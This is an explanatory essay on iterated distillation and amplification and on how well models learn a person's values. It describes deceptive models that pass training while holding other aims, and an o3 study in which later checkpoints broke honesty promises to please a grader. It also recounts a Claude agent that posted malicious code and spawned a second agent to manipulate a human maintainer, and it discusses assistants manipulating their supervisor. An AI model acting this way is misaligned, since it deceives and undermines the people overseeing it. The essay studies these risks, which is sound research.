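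Three models could match the group's answers on every training question for different reasons. The first works out what Ana would conclude with her assistants. The second works out which answer will get the best mark. The third has some other aim and gives matching answers only because it expects developers to retrain it otherwise. The three may behave very differently once they are moving Ana's money and nobody marks the result. The first would carry on as before, the second would no longer have anything to aim at, and the third could pursue its other aim.

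Hubinger considers two ways to catch the second and third models. In the first, Ana and her assistants inspect each new model before it becomes the next assistant, using tools that examine its internal workings and questions designed to expose it. Since the inspectors include the previous model, they are at least as capable as the process the new model learned to copy. But the new model might compress that process so efficiently that it becomes more capable than its inspectors. Even a less capable model might escape detection, because hiding an aim may be easier than finding one.

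The second way is to make inspection part of training, so that every step pushes the model away from deception before it develops. But the model may instead learn to pass the inspection.

Inspectors might do better to look for a simpler property that rules out deception. Hubinger proposes *myopia*. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, regardless of the answer's effects. A model that chooses answers for their effects could do subtle damage inside the loop. For example, it might give simpler, less useful replies because they make the person reading them easier to predict. Ana's assistants could nudge her towards round numbers, which would make her easier for the next model to match.

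### Models that learn what the grader wants

In 2020 these were arguments about what might happen, but by 2026 researchers could measure part of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run, in which an automated *grader* scores the model's outputs. The researchers wanted to know whether the model did what its developers wanted or what the grader would score highly, which is impossible to tell when the two agree.

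They therefore made them disagree. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
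|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leadership prefers finishing the task in the right-hand column. The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, preference for the grader also tended to grow during the run, though the strength of the trend varied.

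Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into training documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test and act accordingly. Their first attempts used only one authority and failed because models inferred that if one authority liked something, the others probably did too. They therefore always set two authorities against each other.

The versions came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so we can't infer from them how often the released o3 would break a promise. The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest.

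A model that seeks reward can still behave faultlessly, which is a problem for distillation. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward-hacking*, getting a high reward by unintended actions, from *reward-seeking*, working out what will be rewarded and doing that. A model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking if, for example, it considers rigging the tests that its code must pass, decides that a grader would probably notice, and writes proper code instead. If Ana's model reasoned this way, all its training answers could be the ones she would want.

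It is uncertain how much of an aim these models have. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current models as trying to *appear* successful, but attributes most of this to a jumble of motivations that did well in training, not to a coherent goal or deliberate sabotage. Ana's model would then be like an employee who has learned what a good report looks like. She would have less to fear from it, but she still couldn't take a well-presented plan for dividing her savings as evidence of sound reasoning.

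Myopia may offer less protection here than Hubinger hoped. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that reinforcement learning can teach models to pursue reward within a single training example, and to take extreme actions to get it. Such a model is myopic, but it still chooses its actions for their effect on the score, and a single example may now be a long task with many opportunities to cheat. Hubinger's stricter kind of myopia, in which the model's only goal is to match a fixed standard, suits training by imitation better than training by reward. The post suggests that giving the model robust values before the reward training starts is more promising.

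The o3 results are most relevant to distillation by reward. In pure imitation, no judge scores the model, so studying the judge would help it less. But anyone building IDA today would probably start from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and that training could have given A(0) the habit of studying its judge.

### Christiano's warning

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The lectures presented training on people's ratings as a temporary fix, because it teaches a model to get a high score rather than to help people. He also told the audience that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

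One of his examples came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field recounts it, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. In Meinke's terms this looks like reward-hacking, since the agent pursued its task by means nobody intended. We can't tell from this whether the agent was thinking about a score, but it did manipulate the person who was supposed to check its work, which is Ana's role in IDA.

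Ana and her assistants together should be harder to fool than Ana alone. But according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano now thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A model that aims for the group's approval will give better answers as the group gets better at judging them, but it will still be aiming for approval.

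### How close today's reasoning models come

Developers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. For mathematics and programming, a computer checks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Developers also train faster models on the answers of slower ones. If we count extra thinking time as a kind of amplification, the result resembles IDA with one symbol missing:

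A(n+1) = Distil(Think(A(n)))

The model's slow answers become training data for its successor, whose own slow answers should be even better. This works as a way to turn compute-heavy reasoning into quick answers, on a scale far beyond the puzzles of 2018.

Training on problems with checkable answers, though, is closer to *Expert Iteration*, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero, than to IDA, because an external result guides the training. In IDA, the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies.

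For questions like Ana's, which have no checkable answer, developers rely on ratings from many people, or on other models that grade answers according to written instructions. The judgements used in training then come from those raters, the people who wrote the instructions, and the huge body of text the model first learned from, rather than from Ana.

Suppose such a model counts a benefit to one's own child at one and a half times the same benefit to a stranger, where Ana settled on three. With her other figures unchanged, the pensions score 1.5 and the fund 2.1, so the fund gets £320,000 and the pensions get nothing. More thinking might correct the arithmetic or improve the estimate of the fund's survival. It might even change the weight, if the model found a good argument, but nothing would make it move towards *Ana's* three. The loop stops changing the model when its quick answers agree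 with its slow ones, and they could agree on a division that Ana would reject.

Ana can tell the model about her family, read its reasoning and object to the weight. This is a form of amplification that anyone with access to a current model can try. But her corrections affect only that conversation unless someone trains the next model on them. IDA would save the exchange, including the subquestions she chose and the replies she overruled, and use it to train H′ to do her part.

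IDA doesn't need Ana to answer every question either. The 2018 procedure used H′ for most of them, and Hubinger notes that the model itself could stand in for the person some of the time, for example when it is confident. It matters that Ana keeps giving her own judgements, and that someone asks her about the cases where the model is confident and wrong. A modern language model could probably learn her part from far fewer examples than one trained from scratch, because it has already learned a great deal about how people reason about money and children, but where her examples run out, it will fill the gaps with what other people would have said.

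## How accurately models learn one person's values

IDA begins with A(0), a model that answers simple questions roughly as Ana would. Social scientists have built similar models to run surveys and experiments without respondents, and have measured how often a model's answers match a particular person's.

The scores mean little unless they are compared with two others. The first is the score of a model that knows nothing about the person, which will still guess many answers correctly because people agree about a lot. The second is how often the person gives the same answers when asked again two weeks later, since a model can't reasonably be expected to match answers that the person would change.

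### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on current issues, and followed up on what they said. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model then received what the researchers knew about each person, with instructions to answer as that person would. The first analysis used GPT-4o. The figures below come from a later one with Claude Opus 5.5, and give the share of survey questions on which the model chose exactly the person's answer:

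| Source of the answers | Matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details predicted people's answers barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic model's accuracy and people's own consistency. The model still scored 67.1% after the researchers deleted four fifths of each interview at random, so much less material would have worked nearly as well.

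Some of this success comes from careful reading of the interviews. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but participants had still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and given a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Inferring that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, for example, doesn't require any grasp of what the student values.

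The games are closer to Ana's problem, because the players decide what to do with money they could keep. The interviews didn't improve predictions of these decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with the interview and survey answers was wrong by 0.29 on average, the demographic model by 0.27, and a rule that predicted the average choice for everyone by 0.28. People's second choices differed from their first by 0.21. If a model of Ana were wrong by 0.29 of her £400,000, it would be off by £116,000. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. On reflection, Ana might endorse her expressed values over her behaviour, in which case the model's error would matter less, but the study doesn't test that.

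### Digital twins, and why the findings differ

A *digital twin*, in this research, is a model that has a person's earlier answers and predicts their later ones. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put 500 questions to 2,058 Americans, over about two and a half hours each. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money and risk. The researchers held back the answers to 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biases, and asked the twins to predict them. For questions with a numerical scale, they scored closeness:

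accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| ÷ range of the scale

The score measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that says 6 when the person says 5 scores 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, which is 88% of the 81.7% that the people themselves scored when they repeated the tasks. Random guessing scores 59.2%, so the twins covered only 56% of the distance from guessing to the people's own consistency.

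*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, harder test: 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, measuring 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Twins with the full record of 500 answers scored 74.8%, twins with only demographic details scored 74.6%, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 73.4%. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.20, where 1 would mean that both sets of answers ranked people in the same order.

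Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Park and colleagues' original analysis calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Suppose nearly everyone agrees strongly that parents should feed their children and rejects cruelty to dogs. If a model predicts the usual answers for everyone, its predictions will correlate almost perfectly with each person's answers across questions, even though they don't show whether Ana cares more about dogs than her neighbour does. Only the correlation across people would reveal this failure.

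A model can also improve in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model predicts 3 for both, and a full twin predicts 3 and 5. Each prediction is wrong by one point, but only the twin's predictions show which person feels less in control.

The different measures don't fully explain the different results, and the questions probably matter more. Park and colleagues found their gains on attitudes to politics, religion, family and similar topics, which participants had just talked about for two hours or answered related questions on. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about unfamiliar situations. When Park and colleagues tested choices in games, a richer record didn't make their model more accurate either, so the two sets of results conflict less than the headline figures suggest. Models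 may also do better on well-known experiments because they have read about them. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly tended to stay with a preselected option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same tendency. The choice of language model seems less important. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and no version reached a correlation above 0.232.

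The way the twins were wrong matters most for Ana. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins were more accurate for richer, better-educated people with moderate political views. Park and colleagues' later analysis is more encouraging about whether a model can capture the individual. Their best-informed model gave the same answer as the person on 73% of questions and the same answer as the uninformed model on 64%.

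A model can give a more sensible answer than Ana without being any closer to what she would conclude on reflection. One of Toubia and colleagues' questions describes a flu that has a 10% chance of killing people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but carries a 5% chance of death. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Some of those who refused might change their minds after comparing the numbers. Others might hold, however long they thought about it, that it is worse to die from something they chose to take. The twins' answers don't help us tell these two groups apart, because nearly all the twins accepted the vaccine.

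### A value or something that accompanies it

Even a perfect record of a person's choices would fit several accounts of what they care about. If Ana spent twenty years helping her children when they asked, a model might learn that she puts family first, or that she gives to whoever asks. We could find out which it learned by having it predict whether she would help a son who is too proud to ask, and whether she would help a stranger who asks.

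Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test on this principle. They distinguish deep values, which people want to have when they reflect, from shallow preferences, such as a liking for formal language. Write v₁ and v₂ for two values and s₁ and s₂ for two surface features:

1. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user, who always picks an option with v₁ and s₁ over one with v₂ and s₂.
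2. The researchers swap the surface features, and the model predicts whether the user will pick v₁ with s₂, or v₂ with s₁.
3. The share of predictions that follow v₁ is the *deep value generalization rate*.

In one example, a user chooses software to review contracts. The user prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects its past errors and always behaves the same way. In the test, the tool that avoids harm always behaves the same way instead of adapting. A model that infers that the user cares about harm will still pick that tool.

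Across nine models, the rate was 30%, and every model was below the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Giving forty examples helped no more than giving five. Reasoning step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because the surface features kept appearing in the models' reasoning. Explicit instructions to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%.

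This result is less damning than it sounds, because the value and the surface feature explain the user's choices in the examples equally well. Neither prediction is strictly a mistake, and real choices are rarely so perfectly confounded. The human participants who checked the material picked the matching option 91% of the time, but their task was easier because Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which value the user preferred. Models also did well when given the values, so their difficulty seems to be inferring which value explains a pattern of choices. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better.

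The design is useful to Ana whatever the current rate is. If every exchange she saves for training has the same confound, the next model can't learn from even ten thousand of them whether she gives because her children are hers or because they asked. It might learn this from a few well-chosen questions about the son who is too proud to ask and the stranger who does ask.

### Inferring one value from another

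Nobody could ask a person about every possible case. People reveal their attitudes to only a small part of what they care about, and an AI must predict the rest. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem* in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, for instance, but has never had occasion to show it.

A music service can predict which new songs someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this statistical approach will work for highly personal circumstances, and it can't work for unprecedented events. An AI that can change more of the world has to judge more of these events.

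His answer begins with the observation that we can predict the wishes of people we have never met. He is confident that the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because scorpions threaten health, and nearly everyone values health. Many values are *instrumental*: a person values one thing because they believe it will help to bring about another. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

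V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that *o* affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference *o* makes to how well they expect things to go with respect to x.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she puts her risk at 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it (the numbers are invented). Then

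Impact(vaccine, flu) = (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = −4 + 10 = 6

If she dislikes needles enough to make r(vaccine) equal to −1, the vaccine is worth 5 to her, and she gets it. If she knew she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would stay at home.

An AI can use the same structure in reverse. It sees Miriam get vaccinated, infers that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. It can then predict that she would rather not sit beside a coughing passenger, although it has never seen her on a train. De Font-Reaulx argues that the usual methods of inferring goals from behaviour miss this connection. They may record that Miriam likes being vaccinated and likes being well, but not that she wants to be vaccinated in order to stay well.

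People may not always calculate in this way. About 45% refused the other vaccine, although its 5% risk of death was half the flu's, so the method could sometimes mispredict their choices. De Font-Reaulx raises a more basic difficulty for extrapolation at the end of his paper. Suppose someone values smoking only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke or do what they would want if they knew the truth, and calls for engineers and philosophers to work on the question together. His theory describes what a person wants given their beliefs, so it can't settle whether an AI ought to serve the person's actual wants or their corrected ones.

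Value extrapolation has to handle choices based on false beliefs. Suppose Miriam has read that the vaccine often causes flu and thinks it would raise her risk to 12%. The impact is now −12 + 10 = −2, the vaccine is worth −3 to her, and she refuses it. With the true figure of 4%, it would be worth 5. A model that predicts Miriam's answer should output "no", while a model of her considered judgement should output "yes". Her fear of flu and dislike of needles are the same in both calculations, which differ only in the probability that she gets flu after vaccination.

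This makes de Font-Reaulx's structure more useful for extrapolation than a list of preferences, since an AI could keep Miriam's basic values and replace her false beliefs. It could do the same for Ana, who thinks that her daughter is comfortable. But someone must decide which of Ana's beliefs are false, and correcting them doesn't change r. Ana first gave her son a weight of two because of a quarrel, and no fact about debts or funds would have changed that weight.

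### Present answers and considered ones

The survey and twin studies score models against the answers people give now. Suppose a year of reflection would change 20 of Ana's answers to 100 questions. A model that gave all of her considered answers would score 80% in such a study, while one that repeated her present answers would score 100% despite missing every change. Even a little thought can matter. In *Please Take a Minute*, Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023) found that people making choices that affected others came to care more about the total benefit over one minute.

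The most direct attempt to predict an individual's slower answers is Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a description of the same project, notes that distillation in its early rounds is a similar task. Volunteers judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as the weight of a blue whale and 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and could revise it again during a further three minutes. In a second task they judged politicians' statements, with up to eight minutes and a search engine. The models had to predict the final probabilities, and their score was the average squared error, so lower is better:

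| Method | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, with all the slow answers in its training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, with about 97% of those slow answers hidden | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test, so the last row is only weak evidence that quick answers, which are easy to collect, can replace many of the slow ones. The slow answers differed too little from the quick ones, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. One of the best methods didn't use information about who was answering. The questions were also factual. The researchers had tried a more personal task, asking scientists to rate how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few took part.

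Later studies have tested whether simulated voters change their views as groups of real people do. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 voters answered questions before and after reading balanced briefings and deliberating. Five models simulated these voters, using 13 demographic details about each, and were given the briefings. The real voters' hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10, while that of GPT-5.1's simulated voters rose by 0.50. For three other models, hostility fell five to seven times as much as it did among the real voters, and for the fifth it hardly changed. When articles on pasta, gardening and chess replaced the briefings, hostility fell by 0.75 among both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's voters. The models were at a disadvantage because they had little information about each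 person and, in the main test, no discussion, but the results still give us little reason to trust the changes of mind they simulate.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used newer models to build agents from the survey records of 498 people in a South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. Even with more information about each person, the agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. In the paper's other simulated debates, about half the agents changed sides, but their final positions were nearly the same when they couldn't see what anyone else had said. A one-line reminder of an agent's starting position sharply reduced the changes. If Ana's model worked like this, whether its answer about her savings changed could depend on whether the prompt mentioned "half and half".

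A proper test would ask people questions about values, give them days or weeks to think, and then ask the same people again. The model would get an interview with each person and their first answers, and would have to predict their later answers before anyone had published the results. Some of the data already exist. *DeliberationBench* (2026) draws on deliberative polls that recorded opinions before and after discussion, with between 393 and 962 American participants in each poll.

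The test would also need people who answer twice without deliberating. In Park and colleagues' survey, about a fifth of answers changed in two weeks. If 30% changed after deliberation, perhaps two thirds of those changes would have happened without it, and a model could score well by learning which questions people answer carelessly. The model should therefore have to beat both the rule that everyone keeps their first answer and the rule that everyone shifts by the group's average. If it beat only the first, it would be predicting how people in general tend to change their minds, and Ana couldn't use it to find out whether she is an exception.

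## Repeating the two steps: what must survive from round to round

After one round of IDA, Ana has a slightly better assistant and can still check most of its work. Christiano intends the rounds to continue until the assistants are far more capable than she is. By then she can't check much of their work, so her trust in A(50) has to rest on how it was built from A(0) over the rounds.

### The argument by induction

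Mathematicians often prove a claim about every whole number by showing that it holds for the first one and passes from each number to the next. The case for IDA has the same form. Let P stand for whatever makes a model safe for Ana to rely on:

1. A(0) has P.
2. If A(n) has P, then Ana working with copies of A(n) has P as well.
3. If Ana and her assistants together have P, so does the model that learns to give their answers.
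4. Therefore A(1) has P, A(2) has P, and so does every later model.

A(0) is weak enough for Ana to test thoroughly. Distillation breaks the chain if it produces a model that gives the same answers but has a different aim. Much of the debate in 2018 was about whether amplification also breaks the chain and what P could be.

"Has behaved well so far" is not an adequate choice for P. A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts imagined an AI whose only fault is that each version uses ten times as much power as the last. The first version uses one watt. The fault is present from the start, but for several rounds it doesn't matter because the early versions use too little power. After ten rounds, the AI uses ten gigawatts, about as much as ten nuclear reactors produce.

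When Armstrong pressed him, Christiano agreed that P must include both good behaviour and the ability to judge a successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's own ability to judge the model after it. This makes the induction valid but makes P much harder to recognise in A(0). Armstrong expected that most candidates for P would either fail to carry over from round to round, or carry over but be too narrow to make an AI good. A candidate that already contained a full account of human values would carry over easily, but then the loop would have contributed nothing.

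### Values or corrigibility

The obvious candidate for P is "has Ana's values". A(0) would have to reflect that she counts a benefit to her own child three times, and that she would be ashamed to let an old quarrel affect the money. Current models are not very good at capturing a person's values in this detail. Even after a two-hour interview with each person, a model predicted people's choices with real money no better than a rule that predicted the average choice for everyone.

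In the version of IDA where each copy sees only a few words, A(1) cannot learn such things, as Wei Dai explained in a comment on Christiano's post *Prize for probable problems* (2018). On Dai's account, A(1) learns *corrigibility* from H, the person in the loop. A model becomes capable enough to learn anyone's values only after many rounds, and it learns them from its user, who may not be H. Ana might be a customer, and H a stranger whom a company has trained to be helpful and to leave customers in charge, in which case IDA would not have amplified Ana's own judgement.

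Christiano uses the word corrigibility more broadly than most, and shutting down on request is only a small part of what he means by it. In his post *Corrigibility*, first published in 2017, a corrigible AI keeps people informed and in charge, helps them find out what they prefer and whether they built the right AI, and makes sure that later systems do the same.

Christiano expects corrigibility to come from an AI that attends to what its user would want it to do *now*. If Ana presses the off button, she wants the AI to stop, so it stops. It can predict this, and that she would object to being lied to, without a detailed theory of her values. Christiano thinks that recognising whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing a good deception, and that smarter systems will be better at recognising this.

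He contrasts this with an AI that has its own version of Ana's long-term values and accepts correction only because correction serves them. Suppose its version counts her children one and a half times instead of three. It would send the pension money to the fund, and Ana would try to stop it. According to its version of her values, her interference would make things worse, so even a modest error about those values could lead it to work against her.

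Dai gave error tolerance as the main reason for preserving corrigibility instead of values. In a comment on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, he added that this advantage might not be real, since learning values had also looked fairly easy before people examined it closely.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Christiano had already drawn a related distinction in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An *ambitious* learner works out what a person wants over the very long term. It could go on pursuing Ana's goals after her death, and before then it might spend months or years on things she would never have thought of doing. A *narrow* learner works out the smaller goals she is pursuing now. It learns that she wants an appointment at the bank on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or that she wants to know what her daughter owes without embarrassing her. It corrects only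 mistakes Ana would recognise as mistakes.

*What is narrow value learning?* defines ambitious and narrow learning slightly differently. Ambitious learning means inferring the standards behind a person's judgements and applying them to new situations, while narrow learning means producing the right behaviour in a limited domain, with no guarantee outside it. Under either set of definitions, helping with the daughter's loans would be narrow, and deciding whether conscious machines count as "people not yet born" would be ambitious.

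Ambitious learning requires answering questions on which people are uncertain and contradict themselves, and Christiano doubts that there is always a unified fact about what someone wants. Narrow learning is more manageable but seems insufficient, because people will eventually want AI to make plans much better than their own. Christiano gives three reasons to think it can do more than it seems to.

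One, familiar from his other work, is that an AI can keep Ana in control and her money safe without knowing how she will finally divide her savings. A narrow learner can also improve her deliberation by detecting what would count as errors by her own immediate standards, such as misreading a figure or forgetting that her son already has a pension. Finally, people who get enough help with small steps may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans.

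On this view, the loop produces an assistant, and Ana extrapolates her values herself by asking questions, hearing objections and changing her mind. Her considered judgement is still what she would conclude after extensive deliberation, much as in Christiano's earlier definitions, but nobody has to train it into a model. An AI that is wrong about the weight of three can still be useful to her as long as it keeps asking.

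This avoids the hardest part of the Value Extrapolation Problem without solving it. Ana will still die before she has finished thinking. After her death, a corrigible AI could follow her last instructions or take new ones from her children, who stand to gain. If it tried to estimate what she would have concluded, it would be doing ambitious value learning. She could ask for that estimate while she is alive, and a corrigible AI would answer honestly and wait for her decision, but corrigibility wouldn't make the estimate accurate. So on this reading IDA could still help extrapolate values, but someone has to show separately that its answers about them are accurate.

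### Armstrong's objection: aligned at which tasks?

Armstrong argued in his 2018 critique that "preserving alignment" is not a meaningful requirement, because whether an AI is aligned depends on what it can do. A spam filter, for example, acts in its user's interests as long as it can only filter spam. He accepted that a developer can probably make A(n+1) as trustworthy as A(n), provided that A(n+1) keeps to T(n), the tasks that A(n) performs, and P(n), the policies open to A(n).

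But each round is meant to produce a model that does more, so A(n+1) must be aligned on T(n+1) using P(n+1). Experience with A(n) provides much less evidence about whether it will be. For example, if an assistant has only drafted answers for Ana, nobody has seen what it does with access to her bank account, even if its drafts were impeccable.

The assistants also influence the person who is supposed to supervise them. In later rounds, Ana depends on them to summarise information and predict consequences. Armstrong points out that their choice of words can push her towards almost any decision without a single false statement. The assistants don't have to collude to do this, because a shared bias is enough.

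Such a bias could arise by accident. Suppose Ana asks several assistants for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan she likes. Distillation then favours models that quickly produce plans she likes. Armstrong suggests that after about four more rounds, the assistants might be experts at manipulating her, and the tools she would use to notice it would also be corrupt. Looking harder for corrupt assistants could also select for those that appear most innocent.

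People in the loop can cause trouble too. Suppose the H of an early round doesn't trust the people who will direct the later, more powerful models. He might use his assistants to find wording that will sway those people. Even if he meant well, distillation would then teach the next model to manipulate people.

Armstrong concluded that the rounds take "a random walk in the space of minds", each step guided by an imperfect local test. Dai replied that corrigibility also guides the process, because each model tries to help the user and keep them in control. He conceded that this works only if H is trying to be corrigible, so it wouldn't protect a religious fanatic who used the loop to spread their faith. Armstrong remained doubtful, partly because corrigibility doesn't resolve contradictions in what people want. Christiano said he didn't see why inconsistent values would be a problem for corrigibility.

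Christiano is right that an AI can keep Ana informed while leaving her torn between her children and the fund. But Armstrong's point about tasks and power applies to corrigibility as well as to values. A(3) may have kept Ana informed because it never knew anything worth hiding. Armstrong's objection about manipulation is also harder to answer than his objection about contradictions, because an AI that summarises a thousand pages for Ana has to decide what to leave out.

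Armstrong imagined one way the method could succeed. People might run it for a limited number of rounds, with special precautions that wouldn't work indefinitely, and then ask A(10) to help work out how to extract human values. He thought this much more plausible than continuing until A(n) was simply good.

### Yudkowsky's objection: parts, wholes and imperfect copies

Yudkowsky sent Christiano his objections in 2018, and Christiano wrote replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky began with amplification. Suppose good and honest people operate a giant computer by hand, each following simple rules for changing symbols. The computer might be designing a weapon. None of the operators understands the design, so their goodness has no effect on it, even if each is free to refuse a step that looks wrong. Similarly, each copy in a large tree of Anas could answer her small question kindly and honestly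 while the tree as a whole carried out a plan that no copy had seen.

Yudkowsky asked how copies who live for a day and can barely learn algebra could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Either some copies would have to understand the method, which takes longer than a day, or the group would be carrying out a calculation that no member understood.

Christiano argued that an AI becomes misaligned only when something in the system pushes it that way, such as a search for whatever earns the highest rating. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful searching, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He denied that this relies on good parts to make a good whole, but agreed that if the combined copies did start such a search, everyone would be "back to square one". He thought the remaining disagreement was largely about whether thinking can be split into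 pieces that people understand, and hoped experiments would settle it. The experiments so far are not encouraging for questions that depend on context, as most of Ana's do.

Yudkowsky's other objection concerned distillation. He argued that an AI able to imitate a person exactly might already be too dangerous to train, because it would need all the person's abilities as well as its own. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't be enough, just as a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He still thought exact imitation would be a real advance. A model that did exactly what a decent person would do would be as trustworthy as that person, and developers would avoid the usual dangers of rewarding an AI for approval.

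Real models will therefore be imperfect copies, and the kind of imperfection matters a great deal. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy that behaved just like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, but not with one that had merely fooled a human examiner, since it could differ from the original in any way the examiner failed to notice. He gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also secretly sends signals by manipulating the computer's memory. It's easy to test that the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else.

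The errors can also compound, because A(1) is an imperfect copy of Ana and her helpers, and A(2) is an imperfect copy of a group that already consists mostly of imperfect copies. Yudkowsky would want to know that Ana's decency survives both kinds of imperfection before taking the scheme seriously as a practical plan.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he didn't depend on it. He expected imperfect models to "mess up all over the place" without working against their users, if developers solved two problems. An overseer more capable than the model would have to see what the model was really doing, and training would have to rule out disastrous behaviour even in rare situations. He said he would largely agree that he was doomed if anyone convinced him that either problem was impossible to solve. He also agreed that a safe method ten times slower than its competitors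 would almost certainly fail, so developers can't protect the chain by checking everything many times.

This reply answers the objection about exactness, since Ana can accept an assistant that is clumsier than she is. But the induction still depends on inspectors, both people and models, finding faults they would not have thought to look for. A later exchange that year suggests how far apart the two men were. Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment techniques would keep working as AI scaled up, without much new effort each time. He estimated that Yudkowsky put the chance that they wouldn't at more than 90%.

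### Dai's objection: what a fragment of a person can teach

Dai won half of Christiano's prize money for arguing that a model might be unable to learn corrigibility safely. If Ana were helping a neighbour with his will, she would form an impression of him, use it to work out what his instructions meant, and balance them against his morals and his wish to stay in charge. She could explain very little of how she did this. Her skill works only when she sees the whole case, just as a translator's feel for a sentence depends on seeing all of it.

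The small messages in Christiano's security scheme would prevent her from seeing it. Dai expected the resulting overseer to be too literal and to miss ambiguities without realising it. The group could learn about helpfulness from books or other people, but it would face the same choice again, because large pieces of text might corrupt it and small ones would leave out what it needed to learn.

This objection is much weaker against versions that let people see everything. Dai thought such a version looked "plausibly safe on its face", and he worried that governments and companies might therefore be tempted to deploy it before anyone knew whether alignment lasted over many rounds, whereas an obviously dangerous AI might make them hesitate. Developers today would almost certainly let the model read the whole letter from Ana's daughter, and so give up the protection that small messages were meant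 to provide.

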